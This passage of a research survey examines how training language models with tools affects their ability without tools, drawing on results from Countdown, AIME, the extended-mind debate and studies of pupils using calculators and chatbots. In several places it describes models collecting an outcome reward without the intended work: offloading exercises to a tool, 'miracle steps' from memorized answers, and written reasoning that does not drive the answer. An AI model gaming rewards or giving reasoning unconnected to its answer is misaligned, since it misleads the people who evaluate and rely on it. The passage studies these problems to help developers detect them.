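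The last row of the table shows a version trained by distillation alone, with the same 30,000 examples, the same tools' outputs and an equal total training budget. It scored 73.0, which is 2.2 of the 3.5 points that the full method gained over the control. It was slightly ahead of the full method on reasoning, at 67.2 against 66.8, but behind on perception and general questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a tool as a teacher, and a smaller part from letting the model call the tool and then taking it away. Cui and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so the remaining 1.3 points could shrink in repeated runs.

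Cui and colleagues base their claim of new ability on three benchmarks, where their model outperformed the original Qwen2.5-VL at up to 256 attempts per question. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the gap widened as the number of attempts increased. But the trained model had also learned from examples written by a model with 235 billion parameters, and those examples could have given it new ability before reinforcement learning began. The no-tool control had learned from the same examples, so comparing the trained model with it at up to 256 attempts would test the claim properly.

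Cui and colleagues turned off the tools to measure these scores. When they also removed the instructions about tools from the prompt, the average score fell by less than 1.6 per cent of its value. Unlike the Countdown model with the constant calculator, this model doesn't collapse, because it writes the tool's reply itself.

### Withdrawing guidance and keeping the tools

Other researchers apply the same gradual withdrawal to something other than a tool, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about skill without tools.

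Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, studied models that answer questions about large codebases. The full harness gives a model search and reading tools, a record of its progress, a prescribed order of work, and a check on its draft answer. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations by GPT-5.5, first with the full harness and then with the check, the order of work and the record removed one after another. The models kept the tools throughout, and the training did not include reinforcement learning.

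The training aimed to teach the model to make decisions that the harness used to make, such as when it has enough evidence to stop. Tested with tools only, the 9-billion-parameter model improved between the first and third stages from 72.0 to 77.0 out of 100 on one benchmark and from 74.6 to 77.7 on another. The 35-billion-parameter model improved by 0.4 and 1.4 points. GPT-5.5 both wrote the demonstrations and graded the answers, so a model that picked up its style might have scored higher as a result.

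The later models had also had more training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gains to the order of withdrawal without controls trained for equally long. Their tables do include models that learned only from demonstrations with tools and no other support, which are a rough counterpart to a no-tool control. The gradually weaned models trained for longer and beat these by 4.5 and 0.2 points at the smaller size and by 0.5 and 2.2 points at the larger, so the extra support during training may have helped a little.

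The format of the demonstrations mattered far more. Before any fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.9 with tools only. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on complete recordings of work with the full harness, it scored 16.5. When they instead split the recordings into single decisions and made the model write out the reasoning that the harness had supplied, it scored 72.0. The missing harness can't fully explain the drop to 16.5, because a model trained on complete recordings and tested with tools only in both cases still scored just 32.5. As with the calculator demonstrations in Countdown, fine-tuning on records of assisted work can damage a model before it receives any reward.

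Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLO*, withdraw written advice during reinforcement learning. Their models start with a library of short files on how to go about a task, for example how to look up a property of some person or place. At intervals, training measures how much each file still helps:

help = accuracy with the file − accuracy without it

This is like a tool gap, but for a piece of advice. Training drops the files that no longer help and keeps the most useful of the others, up to a limit that falls to zero by the last stage. A file can be unhelpful because the model has absorbed it or because it was never much use. Cui and colleagues suggest a similar rule for tools, withdrawing each one as the model becomes good at predicting its output, but they leave it for later work.

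Without any advice at test time, Lu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model completed 87.9 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, compared with 78.2 per cent for a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. Across seven sets of search questions, the model averaged 40.8 per cent and the baseline 34.2 per cent. Most of that 6.6-point lead comes from one small benchmark, Bamboogle, where the model scored 63.7 per cent and the baseline 24.0 per cent. Bamboogle accounts for 5.7 points of the lead at this model size and for all of it at 7 billion parameters.

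The search engine was on for all of those questions. Lu and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn to do without instructions, but not whether it can do without the search engine. Work on tool-internalized reasoning (TInR) can be misread in the same way. The model memorizes the documentation of its tools so that it can write a correct call without reading the manual, but it still needs the tool to carry out the call.

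### Costs

The methods that were tested without tools, or come close to it, differ in what they ask of a developer.

| Method | Tool-free comparison | Extra work in training | Saving in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaTIR* | Same training without the price, calls refused | Almost none | 28% fewer calls on AIME 2024, 98% fewer on GSM8K (7B) |
| Chen and colleagues | Early and late training questions only | Eight more attempts per question | 18% fewer searches (4B) |
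| Kumar and colleagues | Starting model | A value model with its own first phase of training | 23% fewer tokens on search questions (7B) |
| Cui and colleagues | No-tool control | A large teacher model, and tools that keep running unseen | 3.6 times faster than with tools |

Training can involve extra work without becoming slower. Chen and colleagues' training steps took 15 per cent less time than ordinary ones on average, because attempts without search are quick and the attempts with search became shorter. But Kumar and colleagues' value model needs careful preparation. When they skipped the first phase of that preparation, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score over five benchmarks fell from 48.0 to 39.8.

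Cui and colleagues' method takes the most compute to train. Withdrawing a tool saves none during training, because the software still has to run every withheld call to see what the answer should have been. Each of the 600 steps uses 512 attempts, so a full run takes about 307,000 attempts. The developer recovers that compute only if the finished model answers enough questions without tools. The training may never be worthwhile for a tool like a calculator, which is exact and takes little compute, whereas the three image tools are neural networks that take time to run on every question.

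## When using the tool is the skill wanted

A calculator is exact and costs almost nothing to run, so a developer who can keep one attached to a model has little reason to make the model multiply long numbers alone. Tool-free accuracy then measures the model in a situation it will never face. When the tool supplies information the model lacks, training can't raise tool-free accuracy. Some solutions are also too long for any model to write out. Using a tool well also takes abilities that a tool-free test doesn't measure.

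### Solutions too long to write

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that tools enlarge what a model can solve. They start from a limit on reinforcement learning in text alone. A model's support is the set of attempts to which it gives a probability above zero. Training can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, so the trained model's support lies within the starting model's. An attempt with a one-in-a-trillion chance is as good as impossible too, so Lin and Xu work with the empirical support, the attempts whose probability reaches some small threshold ε:

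supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Their first theorem states that, for some problems and some ε, the empirical support of a model with a tool contains everything in that of the same model without one, and more besides. The "everything" part rests on the model's freedom not to call the tool. For the "more" part, they imagine a random oracle, a device that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and repeats that string whenever the input recurs. A model with the device copies the string, whereas a model without it has to guess:

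p(attempt without the tool) = 2^−m × p(attempt with the tool)

At m = 256 the factor is about 10^−77, which puts the attempt below any practical threshold.

The oracle is an information-bound case because no calculation yields its output. Lin and Xu mention real hash functions such as SHA-256 as the practical counterpart. A model could in principle work through these line by line, since they follow a published procedure, but the length of the work is an obstacle. A second definition accounts for length. A strategy belongs to the feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and the tool's replies. A program that repeats a check n times is about equally long for any n, but a written account of the checks grows with n. For any budget, only the program fits once n is large enough.

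One of their examples concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. The question is for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, such a polygon exists. Writing x for a / (a + b), the model derives the condition

m arcsin(x/2) + n arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

and then writes a short program that looks for a solution x for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program prints 940. Even at 20 tokens per pair, writing out the checks would take 200,000 tokens, and the models in this experiment had 16,384.

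Yet this problem also has a short solution in text. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side of the equation traces an upward-bending curve from nπ/6 to mπ/6. If one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above it, the curve must cross π. A few more lines rule out every other pair, which leaves 5 × 94 × 2 = 940. Feasible support is a set of strategies, so the theorem shows that the tool makes exhaustive checking possible, but not that the problem was unsolvable without it. A thousand simultaneous equations with no special structure have no such shortcut, so in that case the problem itself is infeasible in text.

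### What Lin and Xu measured

Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a Python interpreter and trained it on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with a text-only model on two AIME competitions and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH.

| Problems solved | Python, pass@1 | Text, pass@1 | Python, pass@256 | Text, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
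| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH selection | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Within 256 attempts, 15.4 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8 per cent only by the text model. The text model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, so the two models differ in training as well as in tool access. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning in text raised pass@1 without raising pass@256. If that holds here, the lead at 256 attempts comes mostly from Python.

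They also tested whether Python helps only on problems that need a lot of computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. On the least suitable problems, the model with Python still led by about 9 points at pass@256. On one such problem, it used code to test special cases before turning to algebra. Only the final answer counted, though, so part of the lead may come from answers that the model found by numerical experiment and could not have proved.

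Calling the tool earlier and more often did not by itself improve accuracy. Lin and Xu changed the training to favour early calls. The average first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the attempt to about 1,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

These results cover the model together with its tool. The theorem compares one set of weights with and without the tool, and Lin and Xu report no test of the Python-trained model without Python. Their proof also relies on the model being free to work in text, and training can make it less likely to do so. For example, the Countdown model that always had a calculator in training often kept calling it after it was removed. Its written solutions may still have had nonzero probability, but many could have dropped below any useful ε.

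### Accuracy as the computation grows

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a benchmark that separates the length of a computation from the difficulty of finding the method. The task is to reconstruct a hidden rule that labels rows of zeros and ones. The rule is a list of terms, each consisting of one switch and three of 12 data bits. A term is on for a row if its switch and its three bits are all 1, and the row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows, and has to name the three bits in the next term from 220 possible combinations.

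The method is the same no matter how many terms the model is given. For each row, the model works out which known terms are on and cancels their effect on the label. The rows still labeled 1 all contain the three bits it has to find. Koplow and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without code.

| Known terms | Sol, text | Sol, code | Opus, text | Opus, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
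| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. When working in text, smaller models' accuracy collapsed with fewer terms. Two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, scored close to chance in text at 31 terms, but the larger one was nearly perfect when it could run code.

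A very small error rate could produce this collapse. On average half the switches are on, so the 32 rows require about 240 checks with 15 known terms, 2,000 with 127 and 4,100 with 255. A model that got each check right 99.9 per cent of the time, and needed every check to be right, would succeed in 79, 13 and 2 per cent of cases respectively. Koplow and colleagues describe the collapse as a failure of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but it could equally well reflect a limit on how much exact bookkeeping models can do in text. Either way, a tool-free score near zero is poor evidence about whether the model can find the method, since the same model writes a working program for it.

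Koplow and colleagues also checked that the models' success depended on running the code, rather than on the extra turns or on writing a program. After the two Qwen3 models had solved a step with 31 known terms, the researchers left the successful program in view, told the models that code would no longer run, and gave them the next step. The models were right at most 0.4 per cent of the time, even after three revisions. This shows that having a correct program in view doesn't make up for being unable to run it. It doesn't show that using code had weakened the models, because both were already near chance at this depth without tools.

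### Deciding when to call

A model with a tool needs to recognize when the tool is worth calling. Models often call a tool when it doesn't help or fail to call it when it would. *TIDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found that tools improved results on mathematics only slightly or made them worse, even where code shortened the written reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to study how models decide whether to call a tool. Its tasks range from ones that need no tool, such as 20 + 20 or the capital of France, to arithmetic in the trillions and facts about invented places that only the tool can supply. In a third group, the model must trace what a program or a timetable does. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters made 1,482 calls. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced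 calls whether or not they were needed. Averaged over six models, accuracy dropped by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the missing judgement in the models' internal activations. They recorded the activations after each model had read a task and before it wrote anything, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the model would fail without the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues found much the same in their study of calculators and search.

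The classifier can also steer the model. The software began each reply with a statement that the model did or did not need a tool, depending on the classifier's prediction. Calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 points on average. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, falling from 79.5 to 69.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters but rising from 83.1 to 88.3 per cent for the 70-billion version.

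"Already know" may overstate this result. The classifier may partly be detecting that a task looks hard, as any task with trillion-scale numbers does. A second classifier, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, did almost as well on one model with a similar number of calls (82.2 per cent accuracy against 84.8). On ordinary question-answering sets, where difficulty is less visible, the original classifier ranked pairs correctly only 67 to 80 per cent of the time.

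Even this skill is defined by the model's accuracy without tools. Sun and colleagues labelled a task as needing the tool if the model failed it alone, so the right decision differs from model to model and changes as a model improves. A developer who wants a model to decide well when to call a tool still has to test it without tools.

### Posing the computation and checking it

A model that decides to call a tool must also send it the right request. In the polygon problem, the only hard part was turning a picture into an equation. The small Countdown model failed at this step because it gave a working calculator the wrong expressions.

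Checking is harder to judge by counting tool calls. Su and colleagues observed that models often work a problem out in text and then call a tool to confirm their conclusion. That can catch an arithmetic slip, but the check relies on every assumption behind the request.

A chemistry problem in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. The problem gives a mixture of three gases, with nitric oxide at 43 torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060. In the part of the solution the paper prints, the model calculates an equilibrium pressure of 37 torr for nitric oxide, then uses Python to put the pressures back into the formula. The result is 0.060 again (the paper prints 0.599, apparently from a misplaced decimal point). But the program used torr, and by convention a constant quoted without units assumes pressures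 in atmospheres or bars. With atmospheres, the nitric oxide would rise to about 265 torr. Unless the constant was meant for torr, the model's check confirmed a wrong answer, and catching the error required knowledge of chemistry.

### From mathematics to other fields

The chemistry problem comes from a test of transfer. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to use Python on mathematics alone, with separate rewards for correct answers and valid calls. They averaged the models' scores on three sets of questions that go beyond competition mathematics to science and other subjects.

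Before training, access to Python lowered the models' scores, from 44.7 to 38.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.8 to 46.6 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one. After training, the smaller model scored 53.2 per cent with Python and the larger one 62.0. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained with Python on mathematics scored between 48.9 and 52.1 per cent, so the transfer doesn't depend on one training method.

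The models clearly carried over something they learned from mathematics, but it may not have been skill with the tool. Practicing mathematics in text, without the tool, can also improve a model's answers in other subjects, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained that way. Part of the gain must come from learning to write tool calls in the required form, which untrained models did badly. The smaller model gained 13.2 points over its starting score without the tool on a broad set of questions drawn from the web, but only 3.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

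### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) give a more radical argument for judging a thinker and its tools together. They argue that a process in the world is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking were it to happen in the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape with a button to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. On this view, taking away a tool lowers the whole system's competence, as removing part of the brain would, so a collapse in tool-free accuracy is unsurprising.

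Clark and Chalmers's best-known case extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They require that the notebook be constantly available and easy to consult, and that Otto trust its contents automatically. They also mention a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the information earlier, but doubt whether it is essential.

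Clark and Chalmers argue that whether a resource counts as part of someone's abilities depends on how reliably the person is connected to it, not on where it sits. The philosopher Brie Gertler gives the example of a calculator that its owner keeps clipped on and uses consistently. Clark and Chalmers are answering the objection that real abilities are the ones we carry everywhere. They grant that these portable resources are of interest in their own right, and tool-free accuracy measures a model's equivalent of them.

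Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the view's main critics, answer that being connected to a thinking system does not make something part of it. A pencil doesn't do arithmetic just because a mathematician is writing with it. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have only the meaning people give them. Finally, they argue that human memory works so unlike a notebook that a science of both would have little to study. This last point applies most easily to models. A network's own multiplication fails more often as numbers get longer, while a code interpreter's doesn't, so a single score for both together mixes two processes that go wrong in different ways.

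A developer can use the conditions without deciding who is right about the boundaries of the mind. Some tools meet these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Built-in code interpreter | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes, in a product that always includes it | Depends on the connection, and pages change or vanish |
| Easy to use | The model sends a program and gets its output | The model must find a query, choose sources and read them |
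| Automatically trusted | Reasonable for the execution, but not for the program's assumptions | Unwise, since sources can be wrong, outdated or misleading |

A code interpreter is close to the clipped-on calculator. Web search is more like a library than Otto's notebook, because strangers wrote its contents and may have changed them since the last visit. A poor search can also displace a correct answer that the model remembers, so the skill wanted includes doubting the results instead of trusting them automatically. In the extended-mind argument, Otto doesn't need to doubt his notebook in this way.

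### When the case holds

How constant the tool must be depends on what the model loses without it. Let r be the share of uses in which the tool works. A model's expected accuracy is then

r × (tool-available accuracy) + (1 − r) × (tool-free accuracy)

The Countdown model that always had a calculator in training scored 0.543 with it and 0.036 without, while its no-tool control scored 0.484 and 0.368. At face value, the tool-trained model does better overall only if the calculator works more than 85 per cent of the time. If it had kept a tool-free accuracy of 0.30, that threshold would be about 54 per cent. Its lead with the calculator was within the margin of error, so the real thresholds could be higher, and if there is no real lead, no level of reliability would justify the loss of tool-free accuracy.

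Reliability is easiest to ensure when the same organization trains the model and runs the software around it. A company that sells a data-analysis assistant with a built-in interpreter can judge the assistant by its accuracy with the interpreter available, as long as the tests use the same interpreter and call limits that customers will get. A developer who releases a model's weights does not control the software that others use to run the model.

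For tool use to be the skill wanted, the tool must also do its step better than the model could, and the user must want the result of that step more than an explanation of it. Inverting a large matrix and looking up this morning's exchange rate meet both conditions, as does the bookkeeping in Koplow and colleagues' task, where text fails because of length. The model still has to choose the computation and notice a wrong unit, so a fair test of the combined system should include problems where the interpreter runs without error but the answer is wrong.

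## When using the tool defeats the purpose of training

Correct answers alone do not fulfil the purpose of some training. A developer may need the model to work without the tool, explain its answers, catch faulty results, improve at other tasks, or show what it can do by itself. A better tool or a second check can help achieve some of these purposes but not others.

### A tool that will be missing

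Suppose a clinic with a poor internet connection runs a model on a tablet. A nurse asks how much syrup to give an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, when each millilitre contains 24 milligrams. The model has to work out that the child needs 18 × 15 = 270 milligrams, which is 270 / 24 = 11.25 millilitres. If it has always sent such calculations to a distant server, it may write a calculator call and never state a dose.

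This counts against training with the calculator only if the model does such sums worse than a control trained without one. The Countdown model that always had a calculator in training did far worse than its control. Without their tool, Ma and colleagues' image models did about as well as their controls, so the possible loss of the tool was no reason to train them without it.

Installing a calculator on the tablet would solve the problem for arithmetic, since it is a tiny program that needs no connection and does these sums more reliably than the model. But a search engine needs the connection, and a second search engine would also fail if the connection were lost. Even Clark and Chalmers, who count a notebook as part of its owner's mind, require the notebook to be constantly available.

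### An answer that needs a reason

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school math problems and let it decide when to use a calculator. In one problem, the model has to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It multiplies 3 by 2, then 6 by 2, and correctly answers 12, but its explanation includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A pupil trying to learn the method needs the explanation, even though the answer alone is enough for somebody buying masks.

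A proof requires more than a long run of successful tests, even when the pattern does hold in every case. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those values would find no exception. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that models made more unsupported assumptions from tests like these when they had Python.

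The objection applies only if the solution omits a step that somebody needs. Few readers of an engineering report need to see the long division. A better tool may be enough for a reader who only wants to be certain that the result is correct. For example, a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. But a formal proof may be too hard for a pupil to follow.

### A wrong result that looks right

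A model preparing an invoice for 12 chairs at £49.50 each leaves out the decimal point and enters 12 × 4950 into the calculator, which correctly returns 59,400. A model that can estimate will notice that 12 chairs at about £50 should cost about £600.

To catch this error, the model needs a rough sense of how large the answer should be and the habit of comparing a result with the original question, but it doesn't need to be good at exact multiplication. The objection therefore holds only if training with a calculator weakens estimation, not just long multiplication. The Countdown experiments didn't measure the two skills separately.

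A second calculator would also return 59,400, because it would receive the same faulty request. It would help if the first calculator malfunctioned, but checking the request requires going back to the invoice. Another program could do that by reading the price independently of the model's request. Kumar and colleagues tested their models with empty, unrelated and garbled search results, all of which are easier to recognize than a plausible wrong number.

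A model that is allowed to decline questions can also use a checker's scores to choose which ones to decline. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models, networks that score solutions, and had the system decline the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest scores. For a model trained on human-written solutions, this cut the error rate on the questions it answered from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, about a fifth of its earlier level. For a model trained only on final answers, the rate fell to about a third. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the written steps are sound, though they didn't test this explanation.

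### Exercises whose answers nobody needs

A developer may train a model on Countdown puzzles, such as using arithmetic to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. The answers aren't useful in themselves, but the developer hopes that practice at planning, including trying a path and backing out of it, will help the model on other tasks. If the model writes a program that tries every expression, it gets the reward without that practice.

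If a tool does the work that training was meant to teach, a better tool makes the problem worse, and rechecking the answer doesn't help, because the exercise is useful only for how it changes the model. Whether the tool defeats the purpose depends on which change the developer wants. Writing a search program is good practice for a model meant to write software. A calculator may also do no harm if the developer wants the model to learn to choose the expression, not to evaluate it.

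The objection also assumes that doing the work properly helps on other tasks, which may not be true. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from another collection. All the models got between 60 and 70 per cent of the answers wrong, with no noticeable difference between those trained on final answers and those trained on steps. The researchers scored only final answers, so they could have missed an improvement in the reasoning.

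### Scores read as ability

A developer may publish a mathematics score to show that a new model reasons better than the last one. If the new model had Python and the old one did not, the score can't show that, and it can mislead readers even if training did the model no harm. In this case, testing the new model again without Python and publishing both scores fully answers the objection.

Even a tool-free score may overstate how well a model reasons. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model without tools, then made it state the final answer without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer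 6.4 per cent of the time.

Mang and colleagues think the model had memorized some of these answers in earlier training. They call it a miracle step when a solution goes wrong or trails off and the correct result suddenly appears. The correct answer was among the 64 candidates for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Still, the model could often reach the answer without the reasoning the problem was supposed to test.

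### Why an outcome reward cannot express the wish

A developer who wants a model to do a certain step itself would like to reward success only when the model, not a tool, did that step. But an outcome reward is the same either way. A model that solves 90 per cent of problems with a calculator gets the same reward as one that solves 90 per cent with its own arithmetic, so training on outcomes alone doesn't push a model towards doing the arithmetic itself.

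A penalty on tool calls makes the reward depend on w, but a small penalty discourages only the calls that the model hardly needs. If a step succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the tool and 20 per cent without it, the penalty would have to remove more than three quarters of the reward before the model earned more, on average, by working alone.

If the tool is removed, it can't do the step for the model, but the reward still does not depend on how the model found the answer, so it can reinforce unsound work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by an 8-billion-parameter model. In the solutions with correct answers, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were right, and an outcome reward would have penalized them.

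### Rewarding the steps

In an early study, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps. Human annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to train a reward model that judged every step. The models in the table differ in both their starting point and the reward used for reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model helped choose among them.

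| Starting point | Reward in reinforcement learning | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

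Uesato and colleagues conclude that getting the steps right requires either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. In the table, though, the model that started from human-written solutions and then trained on final answers made no more faulty steps than the one rewarded for each step. Good demonstrations, with a reward model choosing among the solutions, may therefore explain most of the reduction in faulty steps. The figures are also rough, since the 12.4 per cent becomes 2.1 if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and 22.8 if one is enough.

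A reward model trained only on final answers judged individual steps surprisingly well. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 85 per cent of steps, but matched the answer's eventual correctness on only 77 per cent. Recognizing a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains, where a bad step is more likely to lead to a good outcome than it is in mathematics.

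Mang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the reward itself matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to use the schemes to score solutions from 0 to 10. Two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model then trained for 200 steps. One was rewarded according to these scores and the other for correct answers. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on the scores found a correct and sound solution within 1,024 attempts on 62.6 per cent of problems, compared with 26.7 per cent for the other copy. In a sample of solutions, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

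The results at 1,024 attempts depend heavily on the judge, which was also Gemini. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of unsound solutions, and a model writes 100 unsound solutions with the right answer to one problem, the judge has an 87 per cent chance of accepting at least one. A model that reaches more right answers gives the judge more chances to make that mistake. People who checked a sample found the judge fairly accurate and no more lenient towards one copy than the other. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

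Outcome rewards can still improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, rewarding only the final answer improved models over their starting points at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' results, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than one trained with a better reward.

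Rewards for steps are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if badly specified, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey in textbook form. They also don't prevent offloading. If a calculator supplies 347 × 28 = 9,716, the step is correct, and a reward for correct steps gives it full credit. Such a reward can make a model explain its plan, but it won't make the model do its own multiplication unless the developer also removes the calculator.

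### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps do not necessarily represent the computation inside the network. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed a test for this. They cut a model's reasoning short after each token and make it answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its eventual answer after k of the T tokens, then

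causal importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)

where D measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with hardly any of the reasoning. A separate measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward and no tools. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On the puzzles where both measures ended low, training the model to answer immediately worked at least as well as training it to reason first. Adding a reward for either measure generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. The researchers used small models, and the puzzles with the lowest values mostly came from outside mathematics.

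The same test would work for a model with a code interpreter. An experimenter could delete everything the model wrote after the program returned its result and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the deleted text would be an explanation added afterwards. It might still be a sound proof, which is enough for a reader who only needs a proof, but it would be poor evidence that the model could have solved the problem alone.

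### Choosing a remedy

Removing the tool during training gives a model the most direct practice at the step the tool performs, but it makes success rarer at first and can't supply information the model lacks. Rewarding the reasoning steps lets the model keep the tool and improves the written reasoning that a reader can check. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 to prefer fully reasoned solutions over ones that relied on code. With Python still available, the model left out 46.6 per cent of the reference steps, down from 49.9 per cent, and its accuracy hardly changed.

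Testing without the tool doesn't improve the model, but it takes only one more run of the finished model. It is also the sensible place to start, because removing the tool from training or paying for labels on every step is a waste if the model already has the skill. If the developer is worried about the explanation, someone also has to read the solutions, since Tyrion's 12 masks would have counted as a success in a tool-free accuracy score.

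### What pupils lose and keep

Teachers faced a similar choice when calculators reached schools. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986. About half found no significant difference, but overall, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved their basic skills in every grade except the fourth. Ellington applied Hembree's methods to 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000). Her 2003 article covered 54 studies and found that calculators improved pupils' skills when they could use them on the tests. Results on tests without calculators were mixed but showed no general harm.

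A chatbot can do much more of an exercise than a calculator can. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface. Another used a version designed with teachers' input that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as textbooks.

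During practice, the group with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and the group with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. After the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access. The version with hints largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

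The experiment includes a no-tool control and a test without the tool, a design that most studies of models lack. Its result also fits the idea that a tool harms a skill more when it does more of the work. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to models, and not everything about the cause does either.

Pupils can learn by reading what a tool gives them. In an experiment with 274 participants, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* measured a learning gain of 17 per cent among people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT and 1.85 per cent among those given none. A model also reads a tool's output, but masked training does not directly teach it to produce that output. A worked solution that would teach a pupil the method may therefore teach the model little, unless the model writes out the method itself or the developer trains it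 on the solution.

Developers can control practice completely, unlike teachers, whose pupils can avoid the work by using a chatbot at home. A developer can switch off a model's tool for as many attempts as the training budget allows.

### A short test

A developer can decide which case applies by asking what would still be missing if a perfect tool always did the step.

| Still missing with a perfect tool | What to do |
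|---|---|
| Nothing | Train with the tool and judge the model with it |
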